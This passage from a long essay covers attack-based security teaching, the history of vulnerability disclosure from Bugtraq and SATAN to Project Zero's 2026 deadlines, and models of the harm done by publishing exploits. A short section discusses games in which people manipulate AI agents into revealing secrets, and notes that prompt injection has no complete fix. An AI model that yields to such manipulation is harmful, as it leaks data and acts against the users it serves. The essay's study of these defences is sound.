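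These comparisons show that a field needs some people to attack its products. They are weaker evidence that every defender should do so, since a carmaker's engineers can learn a great deal from crash tests that their colleagues run.

In *Why You Should Start with the Offense*, Kranch (2019) took 116 basic concepts from standard lists of what security students should know and checked which ones existing courses, textbooks and games covered. Offensive teaching covered 103 of them and defensive teaching covered 110. Of the concepts that both covered, offensive teaching treated 32 in more depth and defensive teaching 13. Kranch concludes that the two approaches teach much the same material, and he prefers teaching attack because he thinks it builds more motivation and persistence. His count covers what is taught, which may differ from what students learn. The concepts that defensive teaching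 covered better included monitoring systems and recovering from a breach, which are a large part of many defenders' jobs.

The best-known objection is that students may learn a dangerous skill before they have the judgement to use it well. Hynninen, in *Student Perceptions of Ethics in Cybersecurity Education*, reviewed this literature in 2023 and found that the strongest warnings were based on the opinions of teachers and security professionals, with little evidence of what students did.

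A university also has to consider its own liability. Logan and Clarkson (2004) warned in *Is it Safe?* that the tools students use in a security course might break the university's network rules. Their 2005 paper on the curriculum, *Teaching students to hack*, argued, in Hynninen's summary, that because most students were unaware of their university's rules, they should practise attacks only under supervision, and teachers should design every such exercise with care. This advice doesn't require a university to give up attack exercises.

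Attack exercises also take time from other subjects, including how to build secure systems. *Let's Teach Malware When It's Ready*, a reply to Ledin in Communications of the ACM, accepted malware as an optional subject but opposed making it compulsory. It argued that an undergraduate degree should teach students how to think, and that malware experts did not yet have a theory to teach. Safety measures take up more time. Calgary spent about a fifth of its course on law and ethics before anyone entered the lab, which was probably worthwhile but left less time for everything else.

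Universities have tried several ways to reduce the risk of misuse. Mink reports that the University of Mannheim began its courses with a discussion of law and ethics, that teachers can have students sign a promise not to misuse what they learn, and that some American universities checked applicants for a criminal past. *A Case Study in Malware Research Ethics Education* (Sullins, 2014) describes how the course team at Sonoma State taught ethics and assessed students on it. Background checks would probably miss most of the students that critics worry about, because they identify only people who already have a record, and few twenty-year-olds do.

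### The trial at Aachen

Mink had taught attack techniques for several years and thought this kind of teaching worked, a belief he set out to test in his thesis. In March 2007 he and his colleagues ran two three-day security courses at RWTH Aachen University, one focused more on attack and the other more on defense. More than 100 people applied and about 42 took part, most of them computer science students at Aachen. Mink grouped them by their scores on a knowledge test, then randomly assigned the members of each group to one of the two courses.

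Both courses had the same lectures but partly different exercises. In the Unix lesson, for instance, the offensive group practised removing an intruder's traces while the defensive group practised finding them.

For the final test, each student took over a badly maintained company computer. It had twelve planted problems, including weak passwords, unnecessary services and a rootkit, which is software that hides an intruder's presence. The students had to find and fix the problems and complete three further tasks, for up to 15 points. The test was a sensible choice because it measured how well both groups could defend a system.

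| Measure in Mink's trial | Offensive course | Defensive course |
|---|---|---|
| Final test, all students (out of 15) | 6.11 | 5.70 |
| Final test, students with little prior knowledge | 5.41 | 5.45 |
| Final test, students with more prior knowledge | 6.82 | 5.96 |
| Improvement in knowledge test score | 43.9% | 27.9% |
| Students who considered their own computer insecure | 36.4% | 14.3% |

The offensive group scored 0.41 points higher on the final test. The p-value was 0.529, meaning that if the two courses worked equally well, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in more than half of such trials. A rough calculation from Mink's published margins of error puts the true difference between about 0.9 points in favour of the defensive course and 1.7 points in favour of the offensive one. The trial was therefore too small to rule out either a worthwhile benefit from teaching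 attack or a small disadvantage.

The gap in knowledge gains looks more impressive, but Mink checked only the final test results for statistical significance. The students' new doubts about their own computers are also hard to interpret, because worry evidently doesn't make people careful. Before the courses, 85% of them considered it important to protect their systems, yet only about 30% took precautions such as encrypting data, installing updates regularly or making backups.

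Several problems with the trial favoured the offensive course. The defensive course ran first, and computer crashes and full disks delayed its lectures, shortened its exercises and sometimes left no time to discuss the solutions. When the offensive course ran a week later, the teachers knew how to avoid these delays and had rehearsed their lectures. The teachers were also the researchers running the trial, so their expectations could have influenced the results. Mink thought this unlikely because three teachers shared the work and each taught the same lessons in both courses.

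The trial also compared a lot of attack training with somewhat less, which would have made any real difference between the groups harder to see. Both groups cracked passwords and installed a rootkit. Both also attacked WebGoat, the deliberately insecure website, because Mink's team could not think of a useful defensive exercise for that lesson.

Mink ran a revised version in 2008 at Mannheim and Aachen. He separated the two kinds of exercise more clearly and sent students another questionnaire some weeks later. Mink and Greifeneder (2010), in *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education*, report "a tendency in favor of the offensive approach". Security Journey, which sells training, makes a stronger claim in *Why an Offensive Approach to Security Training Is Effective*, where it cites the 2010 paper as showing that developers who understand attack become better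 defenders.

### Other studies, and what students do afterwards

A New York University study, *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?*, suggests that starting with defence may help. It examined programs that 75 students wrote for an assignment in an introductory security class, some to defend and some to attack. Students who wrote good defensive programs could also write effective attacks, but the reverse was not true. Nobody assigned these students to different kinds of teaching, so the study can't show what caused the pattern. General programming ability could explain why good defenders attacked well, but it doesn't easily explain why good attackers were not equally good at defence. One possible reason is that a single mistake is enough for an attack to succeed, so a defender has to avoid all of them.

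Some newer trials test whether practical training works better than theory. *Cyber Security Training 2.0*, by Huber, Kohlegger and colleagues, compared practical with purely theoretical training on SQL injection, with 28 participants. A trial like this can't show whether teaching attack in particular helps, because a practical course in repairing websites might do just as well as one in attacking them.

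The evidence on misuse is mixed. Hynninen read 110 reflections that students had written over four years at the end of a mostly offensive course. Most described greater awareness of threats and knowledge of defences, and only four described a practical hacking skill without making clear whether it would be used ethically. This is mildly reassuring, but the students were writing for their teacher and knew that the reflection could count towards passing the course, so those who planned to commit a crime probably would not have mentioned it. *Teaching Offensive Lab Skills*, which examined how students behaved after learning to attack, found "potentially a high risk" of inappropriate and illegal use, but still recommended attack exercises together with ethics training. *Ethical hacking in information security curricula* (2016) recommended offering both offensive and defensive exercises.

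None of these studies followed graduates into their careers. A useful follow-up would compare people who had taken attack courses with similar people who had not, and record how many went into security, how well they did the job and how many broke the law. It would need many participants because serious misuse is presumably rare. Even if all sixteen students that Calgary expected in its class stayed out of trouble, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as one in six. Without such data, neither the companies that refused to hire Aycock's and Ledin's students nor the professors who said the companies were wrong had much basis for their positions.

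### When the attack is a sentence

None of these trials involved an AI agent. Attacking an agent differs from attacking a network in ways that affect both the benefits and risks of teaching people to do it.

The first difference is who can take part. Calgary admitted only advanced students, and some of Mink's participants struggled because they knew too little about Linux and the programming language C. A game like GitHub's, where players type ordinary sentences, is open to an office manager who has to decide whether an assistant may read the company's email. People like this often make security decisions about agents, but few would have taken a course in network attacks.

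However, an easier exercise may teach less. To exploit a memory error in a program, a student has to learn how the program's memory works, and that knowledge also suggests how to repair the program. A player who persuades an agent to reveal a secret may learn only that a certain phrasing worked, and it may stop working when the developer changes the model. Knowing the phrasing also doesn't help much in working out which permission the agent should never have had.

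Security teachers have some experience with attacks that need no programming. Hynninen describes an assignment in which Dimkov and colleagues challenged students to get into university offices and steal staff laptops. The assignment made the students more aware of security measures, but they did not find it particularly useful.

Research on training people to resist manipulation offers another comparison. Koning and Bullee cite a meta-analysis by Bullee and Junger of 19 studies with more than 23,000 participants. Training had a medium-sized effect on average, and intensive formats such as games worked better than reading a text. About a third of the interventions had no effect or made things worse, and the benefits faded slightly over time. These results give some support to the choice of a game over a text, but the participants were learning to resist manipulation themselves. Someone who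 builds an agent has to limit the damage when the model is manipulated.

Repairs differ too, because every problem on Mink's test computer had a known fix, such as removing a user or changing a setting, while prompt injection has no complete fix. A defender of agents mostly has to decide what an agent may read and do, and which actions need a person's approval. Attack practice could show students why those decisions matter without teaching them to decide well. If the New York result carries over to agents, the shortage of required repair exercises in the free agent labs is a more serious weakness than it looks.

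Only some of the classroom safeguards carry over to attacks on AI agents. Calgary could keep a student's virus inside a locked room by banning disks and cutting off the network, but an attack on an agent can be a sentence that a student memorises and takes home. Lessons in law and ethics, signed agreements and supervision would work much as before if a university taught the course. But most of the free labs for attacking agents have no teacher or enrolment, so nobody supervises learners or asks them to sign anything.

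A fair test of whether practising attacks makes people better at defending AI agents would be relatively inexpensive. Researchers could randomly assign people to two groups, one of which would spend an afternoon attacking an office assistant while the other secured one. Both groups would then be given the same similar assistant, with far too many permissions, and asked to make it safe while keeping it useful. The researchers could score the results by running attacks that neither group had seen, and repeat the test six months later with a newer model.

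## How software flaws came to be published

Anyone can read about a software flaw on a public mailing list, while a course on attacking computers reaches only the people who enrol. System administrators were already arguing over whether publishing flaws this way was wise almost twenty years before Calgary's virus course. That argument led to today's usual practice, in which the person who finds a flaw warns the software's maker privately and publishes later. The argument has never quite ended, and the best-known publication deadline changed again in November 2026.

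### From closed lists to Bugtraq

In the 1980s, people who knew about security flaws often shared them only with people they trusted. Mark Crispin had come to the Unix operating system from TOPS-20, whose experts regularly discussed security bugs and fixes on a mailing list. In *security bugs*, Crispin (1984) asked whether Unix users now had to settle for "security through obscurity", with a privileged few free to do as they liked on everyone else's machines.

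Neil Gorsuch ran a Unix security list that told its members about serious flaws, mostly with fixes, before they became common knowledge. He rejected security through obscurity, but he also refused to spread methods of attack to the whole world as soon as he heard of them. Gorsuch (1989) explained in *Security mailing list* that the typical member ran the computers of a large university or company, or worked on security for a big vendor. Applicants had to write from an address listed in a public directory as their site's contact. An administrator's account on a workstation wasn't enough, because workstations were so easy to break into that having one proved little about who was writing.

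Small sites ran the same software as large ones and had the same flaws, but their administrators might not qualify for the vetted list. The list also depended on one volunteer, who had 437 letters waiting when he posted these rules.

The official alternative was CERT, an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University that collected reports and issued advisories. Some administrators found it too slow. Barry Shein, who ran an internet provider, told CERT in July 1993 how intruders were secretly recording network traffic. Seven months later he complained that a huge number of sites had since fallen to the same method and little else had happened. In an email reply to Shein, Hawkinson (1994) described a break-in of this kind at another provider, Panix, in October 1993. Panix announced the break-in publicly, against CERT's recommendation, and many administrators replied that the same had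 happened to them.

Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list that November. Its charter invited detailed discussion of security holes, including how to exploit and fix them, and Hawkinson noted that anyone could read it. This was full disclosure, and many posts would rank at level four on the scale of detail because they contained a working attack on a live product.

Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs* describes how the Bugtraq mailing list, the best-known venue for full disclosure, brought hackers together with administrators, vendors' staff and people writing from NASA addresses. At first, nobody edited the posts, whereas an intermediary at CERT might remove information before issuing an advisory. Chasin introduced moderation in June 1995 to reduce noise, and moderators later also used it to limit questionable material, such as credit card numbers and attack code containing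 hidden malware. New operators relaunched the list in August 2026, promising no paywall and no gated access, according to Bugtraq (2026).

Open publication also let people who found flaws put pressure on vendors. In December 1994, Bugtraq's members argued about a group called 8lgm, which had announced a flaw in one company's version of Unix without offering a fix or workaround. One member wanted the group to go away. Miller (1994) preferred 8lgm to CERT, because vendors reacted to a credible threat of early publication but ignored a report to CERT.

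### SATAN

In December 1993 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema went beyond publishing single flaws and posted a paper, *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it*, that taught administrators to examine their own networks as an intruder would. It described attack techniques and defences side by side. They argued that many sites were insecure because their administrators had little time and no easy access to this knowledge, while intruders shared it freely. They admitted that some of the material would be new to would-be intruders, some of whom would use it.

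The two had grown tired of typing their tests by hand, so they wrote a program called SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks) to run them. People who heard about it typically said that it sounded dangerous and that surely the two wouldn't give it to everybody, then asked for a copy.

SATAN, released to everybody in April 1995, examined a network from outside and listed its weaknesses. According to *What SATAN Is*, a page of the program's documentation, it did not exploit any of them, and it gave the user a tutorial on each problem and how to deal with it. Brown (1995), in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, pointed out that all the flaws were already public. Until then, however, only a dedicated expert could find and collate them. SATAN gave a beginner the expert's checklist, which puts it at or near level five, a tool that automates the attack.

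*Quotes about SATAN*, another page of the documentation, collects some of the warnings about the release. The Oakland Tribune likened it to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses, the San Jose Mercury compared it to handing out rocket launchers, and one internet user thought people could die. Farmer also lost his job at Silicon Graphics over the plan. Brown reported that the company had fired him, while Farmer called it a mutual agreement.

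No immediate disaster followed. Two days later, in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, Klaus (1995) congratulated Bugtraq's readers on surviving, though two days was far too short a time to judge the danger. Klaus, whose company sold its own scanner, thought intruders would find SATAN too bulky to run unnoticed on someone else's machine because it needed 32 megabytes of memory. Bicknell (1995) agreed that the danger had been hyped but disputed his reasoning about its size.

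There is little evidence of SATAN's longer-term effects, and opinions about it are much easier to find than counts of the break-ins it caused or prevented. Farmer surveyed more than 2,200 websites in late 1996, and many were still exposed, as the headline of *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack* indicates. A free scanner had evidently not been enough to make administrators close their security holes. Grimes (2005), in *Dan Farmer*, credits SATAN with changing attitudes, writing that few administrators had thought about how hackers might get in before Farmer showed them. This is one journalist's recollection ten years later, in an introduction to an interview with Farmer.

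### "Information anarchy"

By 2001, critics of full disclosure had a stronger case than they'd had against SATAN. Five worms, including Code Red and Nimda, had spread around the world within a year. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, held the security community partly responsible. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) used "information anarchy" to mean publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting a flaw without regard to how people might use them.

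He pointed out that all five worms exploited flaws for which such instructions were widely available, and that they used the published techniques, in some cases with the same file names and identical code. He also disputed the supposed benefits of publication. He argued that an administrator can install a fix without knowing how the flaw works, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He said publication had not frightened people into protecting themselves either, since few users had installed the fixes, which vendors had released before the worms appeared, sometimes a year before. He added that if discussing flaws openly always led to attacks, vendors would stop discussing them.

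Culp thought people who found flaws should work with the vendor until a fix was ready, then publish which products were affected, how much damage an attacker could do, and how to prevent it. This is roughly level one plus the product's name. He accepted that clever criminals would keep writing worms, but hoped to stop relative novices from doing so.

The security writer Bruce Schneier answered within weeks in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), which accused Microsoft of leading a campaign to restrict information about flaws. But the best reply to Culp's aspirin comparison came later, from Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for flaws. According to Google Project Zero (2019), attackers study security fixes and quickly recover the details of the flaws, even when the vendor and the finder withhold them. Defenders can rarely do that much analysis. Keeping the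 details secret after the fix is out therefore mainly deprives defenders, who could have used them to test whether the fix works or to decide which of many fixes to install first.

This reply doesn't refute Culp's point about novices. The identical code in the worms shows that somebody copied it, but not whether the same people would have managed to write the worms without it. Researchers have since tried to measure how publication affects attacks, using more evidence than the five worms.

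### Pressure on vendors

Schneier called full disclosure "a damned good idea" in a 2007 essay, his fullest defence of publication. He argued that keeping a flaw secret makes sense only if attackers can't find it themselves and vendors will spend money to fix it even when it stays secret, and he thought both assumptions were false. A flaw mostly harms the vendor's customers, so the vendor treats it as a public relations problem. Publication makes that problem worse, and the vendor can get some good publicity only by fixing the flaw quickly.

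Schneier supported this with a short history. Vendors ignored flaws that researchers reported privately, and sometimes threatened to sue. When researchers announced a flaw but withheld the details, vendors called it "theoretical". They fixed flaws only when researchers published the full details. Schneier also thought users needed this information to judge their own risk and to choose between products.

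Microsoft's history partly supports him. Goerzen and Coleman recount that in 1997 a programmer named Jeremy Allison released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, and that Microsoft denied there was a security flaw. Hackers kept criticizing the company for years, at conferences and on Bugtraq. By 2002 Bill Gates had declared security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft began hiring some of its critics. But that took five years, and the worms Culp complained about came in between, so embarrassment may not have been what changed the company's mind.

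The claim about users is easier to dispute. Rich (2007), in *How Full Disclosure is Like Torture*, replied that most users have neither the time nor the skill to protect themselves, so they still have to wait for the vendor while attackers have the details. This seems right for a flaw that only a code change can remove, but it is less convincing where users can switch off a feature or stop using the product.

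Marcus Ranum, a security specialist, also doubted the motives for disclosure. He thought it was a marketing ploy that had never been designed to improve security and had created a grey market in attack code, according to smcalearney's *seeking comments on disclosure articles* (2007). Finders do gain reputation and work from publishing, but a self-interested finder can still get a flaw fixed.

Much of the disagreement is about how often anyone has to carry out the threat of full disclosure. Schneier wrote in 2006 that only full disclosure forces vendors to fix problems, and Shostack + Friends Blog's *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006) objected that it is the threat of full disclosure that forces them. In his 2007 essay, Schneier largely agreed, accepting that giving the vendor a head start was a good idea and by then normal procedure, as long as full disclosure remained a threat.

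### From courtesy to deadline

In 2000, a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy wrote RFPolicy, a set of terms between software vendors and the people who found flaws in their products. If a vendor didn't answer a finder's first message within five working days, the finder could publish the flaw. If the vendor replied and kept the finder informed, the finder was expected to help reproduce the flaw and to withhold the details while there was good reason to, and would receive credit at the end.

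Vendors came to call their preferred version "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who published sooner was irresponsible. A writer for the security site DShield detested the term and observed that the arrangement works only if the software's developers are responsible too. In July 2010 Microsoft replaced the term with "coordinated disclosure", which removed the implication. It still wanted people who found flaws to wait for a fix before publishing details, unless attacks had already begun.

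Google's researchers had waited in this way for more than a decade, and Project Zero describes the results as unimpressive. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. The team therefore set a 90-day deadline, after which it would publish whether or not the vendor had fixed the flaw. From 2021, a vendor that met the deadline got another 30 days of secrecy after releasing the fix, to give users time to install it.

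On 13 November 2026 Project Zero replaced these terms with a rule called "Full 90", under which it publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it and gives no one extra time (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

| Fix reaches users on | Details public, 2021 terms | Full 90 (now) | Full 60 (2027) | Full 30 (2028) |
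|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, before the fix |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |
| Day 100 | Day 120 with a grace period, otherwise day 90 | Day 90, before the fix | Day 60, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |

For now, a vendor that works quickly gets a longer period of secrecy than before, unless it asks Project Zero to publish early. Slow vendors are worse off immediately.

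Silvanovich's main reason is AI. Language models help attackers find flaws faster, so an attacker is more likely to already know about a flaw when Project Zero reports it. The models also help attackers work out a flaw from its fix so quickly that 30 days of secrecy after the fix mostly creates a false sense of safety. Project Zero itself now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which is too many to negotiate over one at a time.

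When Project Zero consulted vendors, they objected that an immediate cut to the disclosure period would expose users to unfixed flaws while vendors were still speeding up their fixes. They said it might also push vendors to fix Project Zero's findings ahead of more serious flaws, or lead some to decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero is shortening the period in stages because of these concerns, although the stages are short.

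The deadlines seem to have worked so far. By July 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline and had published 95 of them before users had a fix. It also says one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years. These are the team's own figures. It concedes that some vendors put its reports ahead of other people's, so an unknown researcher shouldn't expect the same treatment.

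Project Zero's record of getting flaws fixed before publishing them depended partly on a grace period that no longer exists. Vendors could get it if they promised a fix within 14 days after the deadline, and they needed it for 238 of the 1,927 flaws reported since February 2015. Without it, if vendors had behaved the same way, Project Zero would have published about 15% of those flaws unfixed, instead of 3%.

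### One flaw, from private notice to publication

Suppose a researcher finds that a specially made photograph can take over a phone. The fault is in image software that a small company wrote and a phone maker built into its product.

The researcher first decides whom to tell. Project Zero writes to whoever is responsible for the faulty code, here the small company. It usually declines to tell anyone else who is affected, because it has seen wider sharing under embargo lead to leaks and slower fixes. The phone maker may therefore not know about the flaw for weeks. Willis (2025) announced a partial remedy in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero publicly states which product is affected and when the deadline falls, but gives no technical details. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) expressed "mixed feelings" about the change.

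If the company does not reply, RFPolicy would let the researcher publish after five working days. Under Project Zero's rule, the deadline runs from the date of the report, so the company gains no time by ignoring it. A researcher without Google's reputation could ask a coordinating body such as CERT to try contacting the company.

If the company does reply, it decides whether to accept that there is a flaw. When a vendor said it wouldn't fix something, Project Zero used to publish the details at once with its own assessment, reasoning that a bug that doesn't threaten security doesn't need secrecy. The terms of November 2026 contain no such exception, so a refused report presumably now waits for the deadline unless the vendor agrees to earlier publication.

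The company then writes the fix and decides when to release it. The researcher can suggest code and check the result, which is useful because a first attempt is sometimes incomplete or introduces a new flaw. Even a good fix doesn't protect a phone until its maker adds the fix to an update and its owner installs the update. Willis calls the phone maker's part of the delay the "upstream patch gap". The researcher has no agreement with the phone maker, and the software company can't make the phone maker hurry.

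If the 90-day deadline passes without a fix, the researcher decides what to do, and Project Zero publishes. It argues that this does little harm because its reports typically cover only one of the several flaws an attacker needs, and anyone able to supply the others could probably have broken in without the report. By its own count, it made exceptions in ten of 2,103 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws that stayed under embargo for 216 days.

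A leak can force early publication. The embargo on Spectre and Meltdown ended six days early, in January 2018, after outsiders noticed unusual changes to the public code of the Linux operating system and began to guess the reason. Open-source projects are especially exposed, since Project Zero considers a public code change roughly equivalent to disclosure, even if it isn't labelled a security fix. Once others have published the details, Project Zero may publish too. Flaws that attackers are already using come under a separate Google policy, which in mid-2026 allowed seven days.

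Researchers can also give up the right to decide when to publish. Some companies pay for a report, or allow access to a product, only if the finder signs a non-disclosure agreement. The company can then postpone publication indefinitely, and the deadline no longer puts pressure on it. Project Zero's researchers can easily refuse such terms because Google pays them a salary, but an independent researcher who lives on bug bounties may not be able to. The users, who have the most to lose, have no say in the agreement.

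If none of this happens, Project Zero opens the restricted entry in its database on day 90. Anyone can then read the technical description, which often includes a proof of concept, even if the phone's owner has not yet installed the update.

### What the process takes for granted

All of this assumes that an identifiable person or company is responsible for the flaw. A private report has to go to someone who can change the product, and a deadline only puts pressure on someone who would be embarrassed to miss it. The assumption already holds less well for the image software, where one company can write the fix but another has to deliver it. Each company can promise less as the number of companies involved grows.

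An embargo also depends on a fix being possible. It gives the vendor time to produce one, and the fix's release is the natural time to publish. Hardware is difficult because a manufacturer can't replace every processor it has sold, which helps explain why the embargoes for Spectre and Meltdown were so much longer than 90 days. If a flaw can only be made harder to exploit, as with prompt injection, it is unclear what the vendor has to finish before the embargo should end. Silvanovich does encourage vendors to prepare other ways to protect users, such as temporarily switching off the affected part of a program.

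Finally, defenders need a head start. An embargo helps them only while attackers don't know about the flaw, and a fix helps only if users install it before attackers work out what it repairs. Silvanovich now considers it reasonable, if imperfect, to assume that attacks begin as soon as a fix is released. Project Zero still sees some short-term benefit in keeping flaws secret while vendors speed up, but it plans to cut the period of secrecy by two thirds in less than fourteen months.

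## What publishing an exploit does to attacks

An exploit is code, or a set of steps, that takes advantage of a flaw. Scott Culp blamed published exploits for the worms of 2001, while Bruce Schneier credited publication with forcing vendors to fix their products. Both could be right, since publishing an exploit may bring both more attacks and a faster fix. Whether users end up better off depends on the size of each effect. Researchers have measured the rise in attacks more often than they have explained it, and AI has since changed how fast attackers find flaws and how fast they use published ones.

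### A simple model of harm

The harm from a flaw is roughly the number of attacks per month, multiplied by the number of months until a fix arrives and by the share of users exposed. Publication can change all three.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose nobody has published a certain flaw, and the few criminals who know about it attack 100 users a month. Half of all users are exposed, meaning they run the faulty version with the faulty feature switched on. The vendor has little reason to hurry and takes 20 months to fix the flaw, so the criminals succeed 100 × 20 × 0.5 = 1,000 times. Now suppose a researcher publishes a working exploit on the first day. Attacks rise tenfold, to 1,000 a month, but the embarrassed vendor releases a fix after one month. The attackers succeed 1,000 × 1 × 0.5 = 500 times, half as many as without publication.

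If exposure stays the same, a tenfold rise in attacks is worth it only if the fix arrives in less than a tenth of the time. A vendor who would otherwise have taken 20 months could manage that, but one who would have taken 90 days would have to finish in under nine. Full disclosure therefore does the most good with the slow vendors Schneier complained about, and can easily do harm when the vendor is already working quickly.

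A private report may do better than either. If the vendor fixes the flaw by a 90-day deadline and attacks stay at 100 a month until then, criminals succeed only 150 times. This advantage depends on other attackers not finding the flaw during the embargo.

When no fix exists, publication can't make one arrive sooner. Over the same 20 months, ten times as many attacks do ten times as much harm unless users reduce their exposure, for example by switching off a feature. Nine out of ten exposed users would have to do this to bring the harm back down to its level under secrecy.

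| Invented case | Attacks per month | Months counted | Users exposed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, slow vendor | 100 | 20 | 50% | 1,000 |
| Exploit published, fix in a month | 1,000 | 1 | 50% | 500 |
| Private report, fix in 90 days | 100 | 3 | 50% | 150 |
| Exploit published, no fix, users do nothing | 1,000 | 20 | 50% | 10,000 |
| Exploit published, no fix, nine in ten exposed users act | 1,000 | 20 | 5% | 1,000 |
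| Warning without an exploit, no fix, some users act | 200 | 20 | 20% | 800 |

The last row is the most hopeful for a flaw that nobody can fix. A warning that names the dangerous feature, without including a working attack, might help users more than it helps criminals. The numbers don't measure how often this happens, but they show that the amount of detail matters most when the vendor has no fix to offer. Any benefit then has to come from what users do, and most users can't do anything with an exploit.

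The model also treats every attack as equally harmful and leaves out attacks that happen after the fix comes out. Many people install fixes late, so much of the harm may come after that point.

### Reporting a flaw or keeping quiet

Publication is easier to defend if attackers would have found the flaw anyway. Rescorla turned this into a formula in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* In his model, a researcher is the first person to find a flaw and can either report it or tell nobody. If the researcher reports it, the vendor publishes the flaw and a fix at the same time, and attackers target people who haven't installed the fix. The damage from those attacks is C<sub>pub</sub>.

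If the researcher says nothing, there may never be any attacks. But an attacker might find the same flaw and exploit it privately, at a cost of C<sub>priv</sub>, until somebody notices. The vendor then publishes the flaw and a fix, and the public attacks follow as before. With p as the probability of rediscovery, reporting lowers the expected cost only if

p × (C<sub>priv</sub> + C<sub>pub</sub>) > C<sub>pub</sub>.

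p has to exceed 50% if private attacks would do as much damage as public ones, and 80% if they would do only a quarter as much. That is a demanding test, even though Rescorla made it easier to pass by assuming that only attackers rediscover flaws. Another honest researcher might find the flaw first, in which case staying silent would have done no harm.

Rescorla could not observe p directly, so he estimated an upper limit. If a program contains 1,000 flaws and people find 100 of them during its lifetime, each flaw has about a 10% chance of being found. The total number of flaws is unknown, but if it is limited, flaws should become harder to find over time, and the slowdown helps estimate how many remain. Rescorla's data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which would imply a practically endless supply of flaws and a very low chance that two people find the same one. He concluded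 that there was no reason to believe disclosing flaws reduces the overall cost of break-ins.

This argument depends on people finding flaws roughly at random. Rescorla thought that reasonable because researchers examine different parts of a program, but admitted that the assumption worked against disclosure. On a mailing list in 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon told him that experience suggested the opposite, since others tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that independent rediscovery was "certainly an open question which hasn't received enough study". Cramer (2004), in *Paper announcement*, also criticised how Rescorla had arrived at a value of p close to zero for most bugs.

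Later data weakened the idea of an endless supply of flaws. Ozment, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, studied flaws in the operating system OpenBSD. In an updated analysis, he and Stuart Schechter found that reports of flaws in the old code did decline, though the decline began later and was slower than he had first estimated.

Rescorla also left pressure on vendors out of his formula. He knew that people defended disclosure by arguing that embarrassment leads to better software, but he found no good data for this and some anecdotes against it. His formula therefore doesn't refute Schneier, who mainly argued that vendors wouldn't fix flaws without the threat of publicity. It is a stronger challenge to people who search for flaws because they believe each one they report leaves fewer for criminals.

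*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* presents a later model that explicitly includes the effort attackers spend finding flaws. In this model, a vendor discloses a flaw by releasing an update, and each user decides whether the protection is worth the trouble of installing it. Disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can search for unknown flaws with little effort. This fits Rescorla's formula, because easy searching makes rediscovery more likely. If searching takes a lot of effort, disclosure gives attackers a flaw they might never have found.

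### When disclosure helps defenders more

The law professor Peter Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, asked readers of the Full Disclosure mailing list how disclosure could both improve security and harm it. He framed the question with two slogans, the computer specialists' "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime warning that "loose lips sink ships".

Swire compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of his article, lists four cases. In the open-source case, attackers learn little from disclosure, but many people can use it to improve the defence. In the military case, disclosure helps attackers a lot and defenders little, so secrecy makes sense. When disclosure helps both sides a lot, Swire calls this information sharing, and when it helps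 neither much, the information is practically in the public domain already.

Secrecy works best against a first attack. An army can surprise an enemy with a hidden trap once, but an attacker who buys a mass-market program can test it thousands of times at home and learn from every failure. Disclosure helps defenders more when there are many of them, nobody can inform them without also informing attackers, and nobody can order them to act. Most software users are in this position, but they also find it hardest to act on what they learn, which limits how much publication can help them.

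Dave Aitel, who ran the company Immunity, thought Swire had missed a basic difference between computers and physical objects. "Do you know if you got hacked today?" Aitel (2004) asked, pointing out that anyone would notice a stolen chair. This is a problem for every estimate of the harm that secrecy prevents, because a flaw that seems to attract no attacks may have victims who haven't noticed them.

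### Attacks before and after disclosure

*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes an unusually direct search for zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before its public disclosure. The study used records from 11 million computers whose owners ran Symantec's security software and had agreed to share data. The records included 32 billion reports on about 300 million different program files that people had downloaded since February 2008.

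They worked backwards from flaws that were already public, looking up the viruses and worms known to exploit each one. They then found the digital fingerprints of files that antivirus software had later identified as those viruses and worms, and searched the old download records for them. If a file had appeared on somebody's computer before the flaw was disclosed, attackers had probably been using the flaw in secret.

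They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and the longest lasted 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. The Conficker worm was an exception, infecting about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it.

After these flaws were disclosed, the researchers recorded between 183 and 85,000 more variants of malicious files exploiting them each day, depending on the flaw, an increase of up to about 100,000 times. They also looked at other flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 for comparison. Exploits for 42% of those flaws appeared in the data within 30 days of disclosure.

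A 100,000-fold rise in variants doesn't mean an equal rise in victims, because a variant is just a distinct file, and one criminal can repackage the same attack many times to get past antivirus software. Bilge and Dumitras doubted that repackaging alone could explain so large a rise and thought other criminals had probably copied exploits that already worked.

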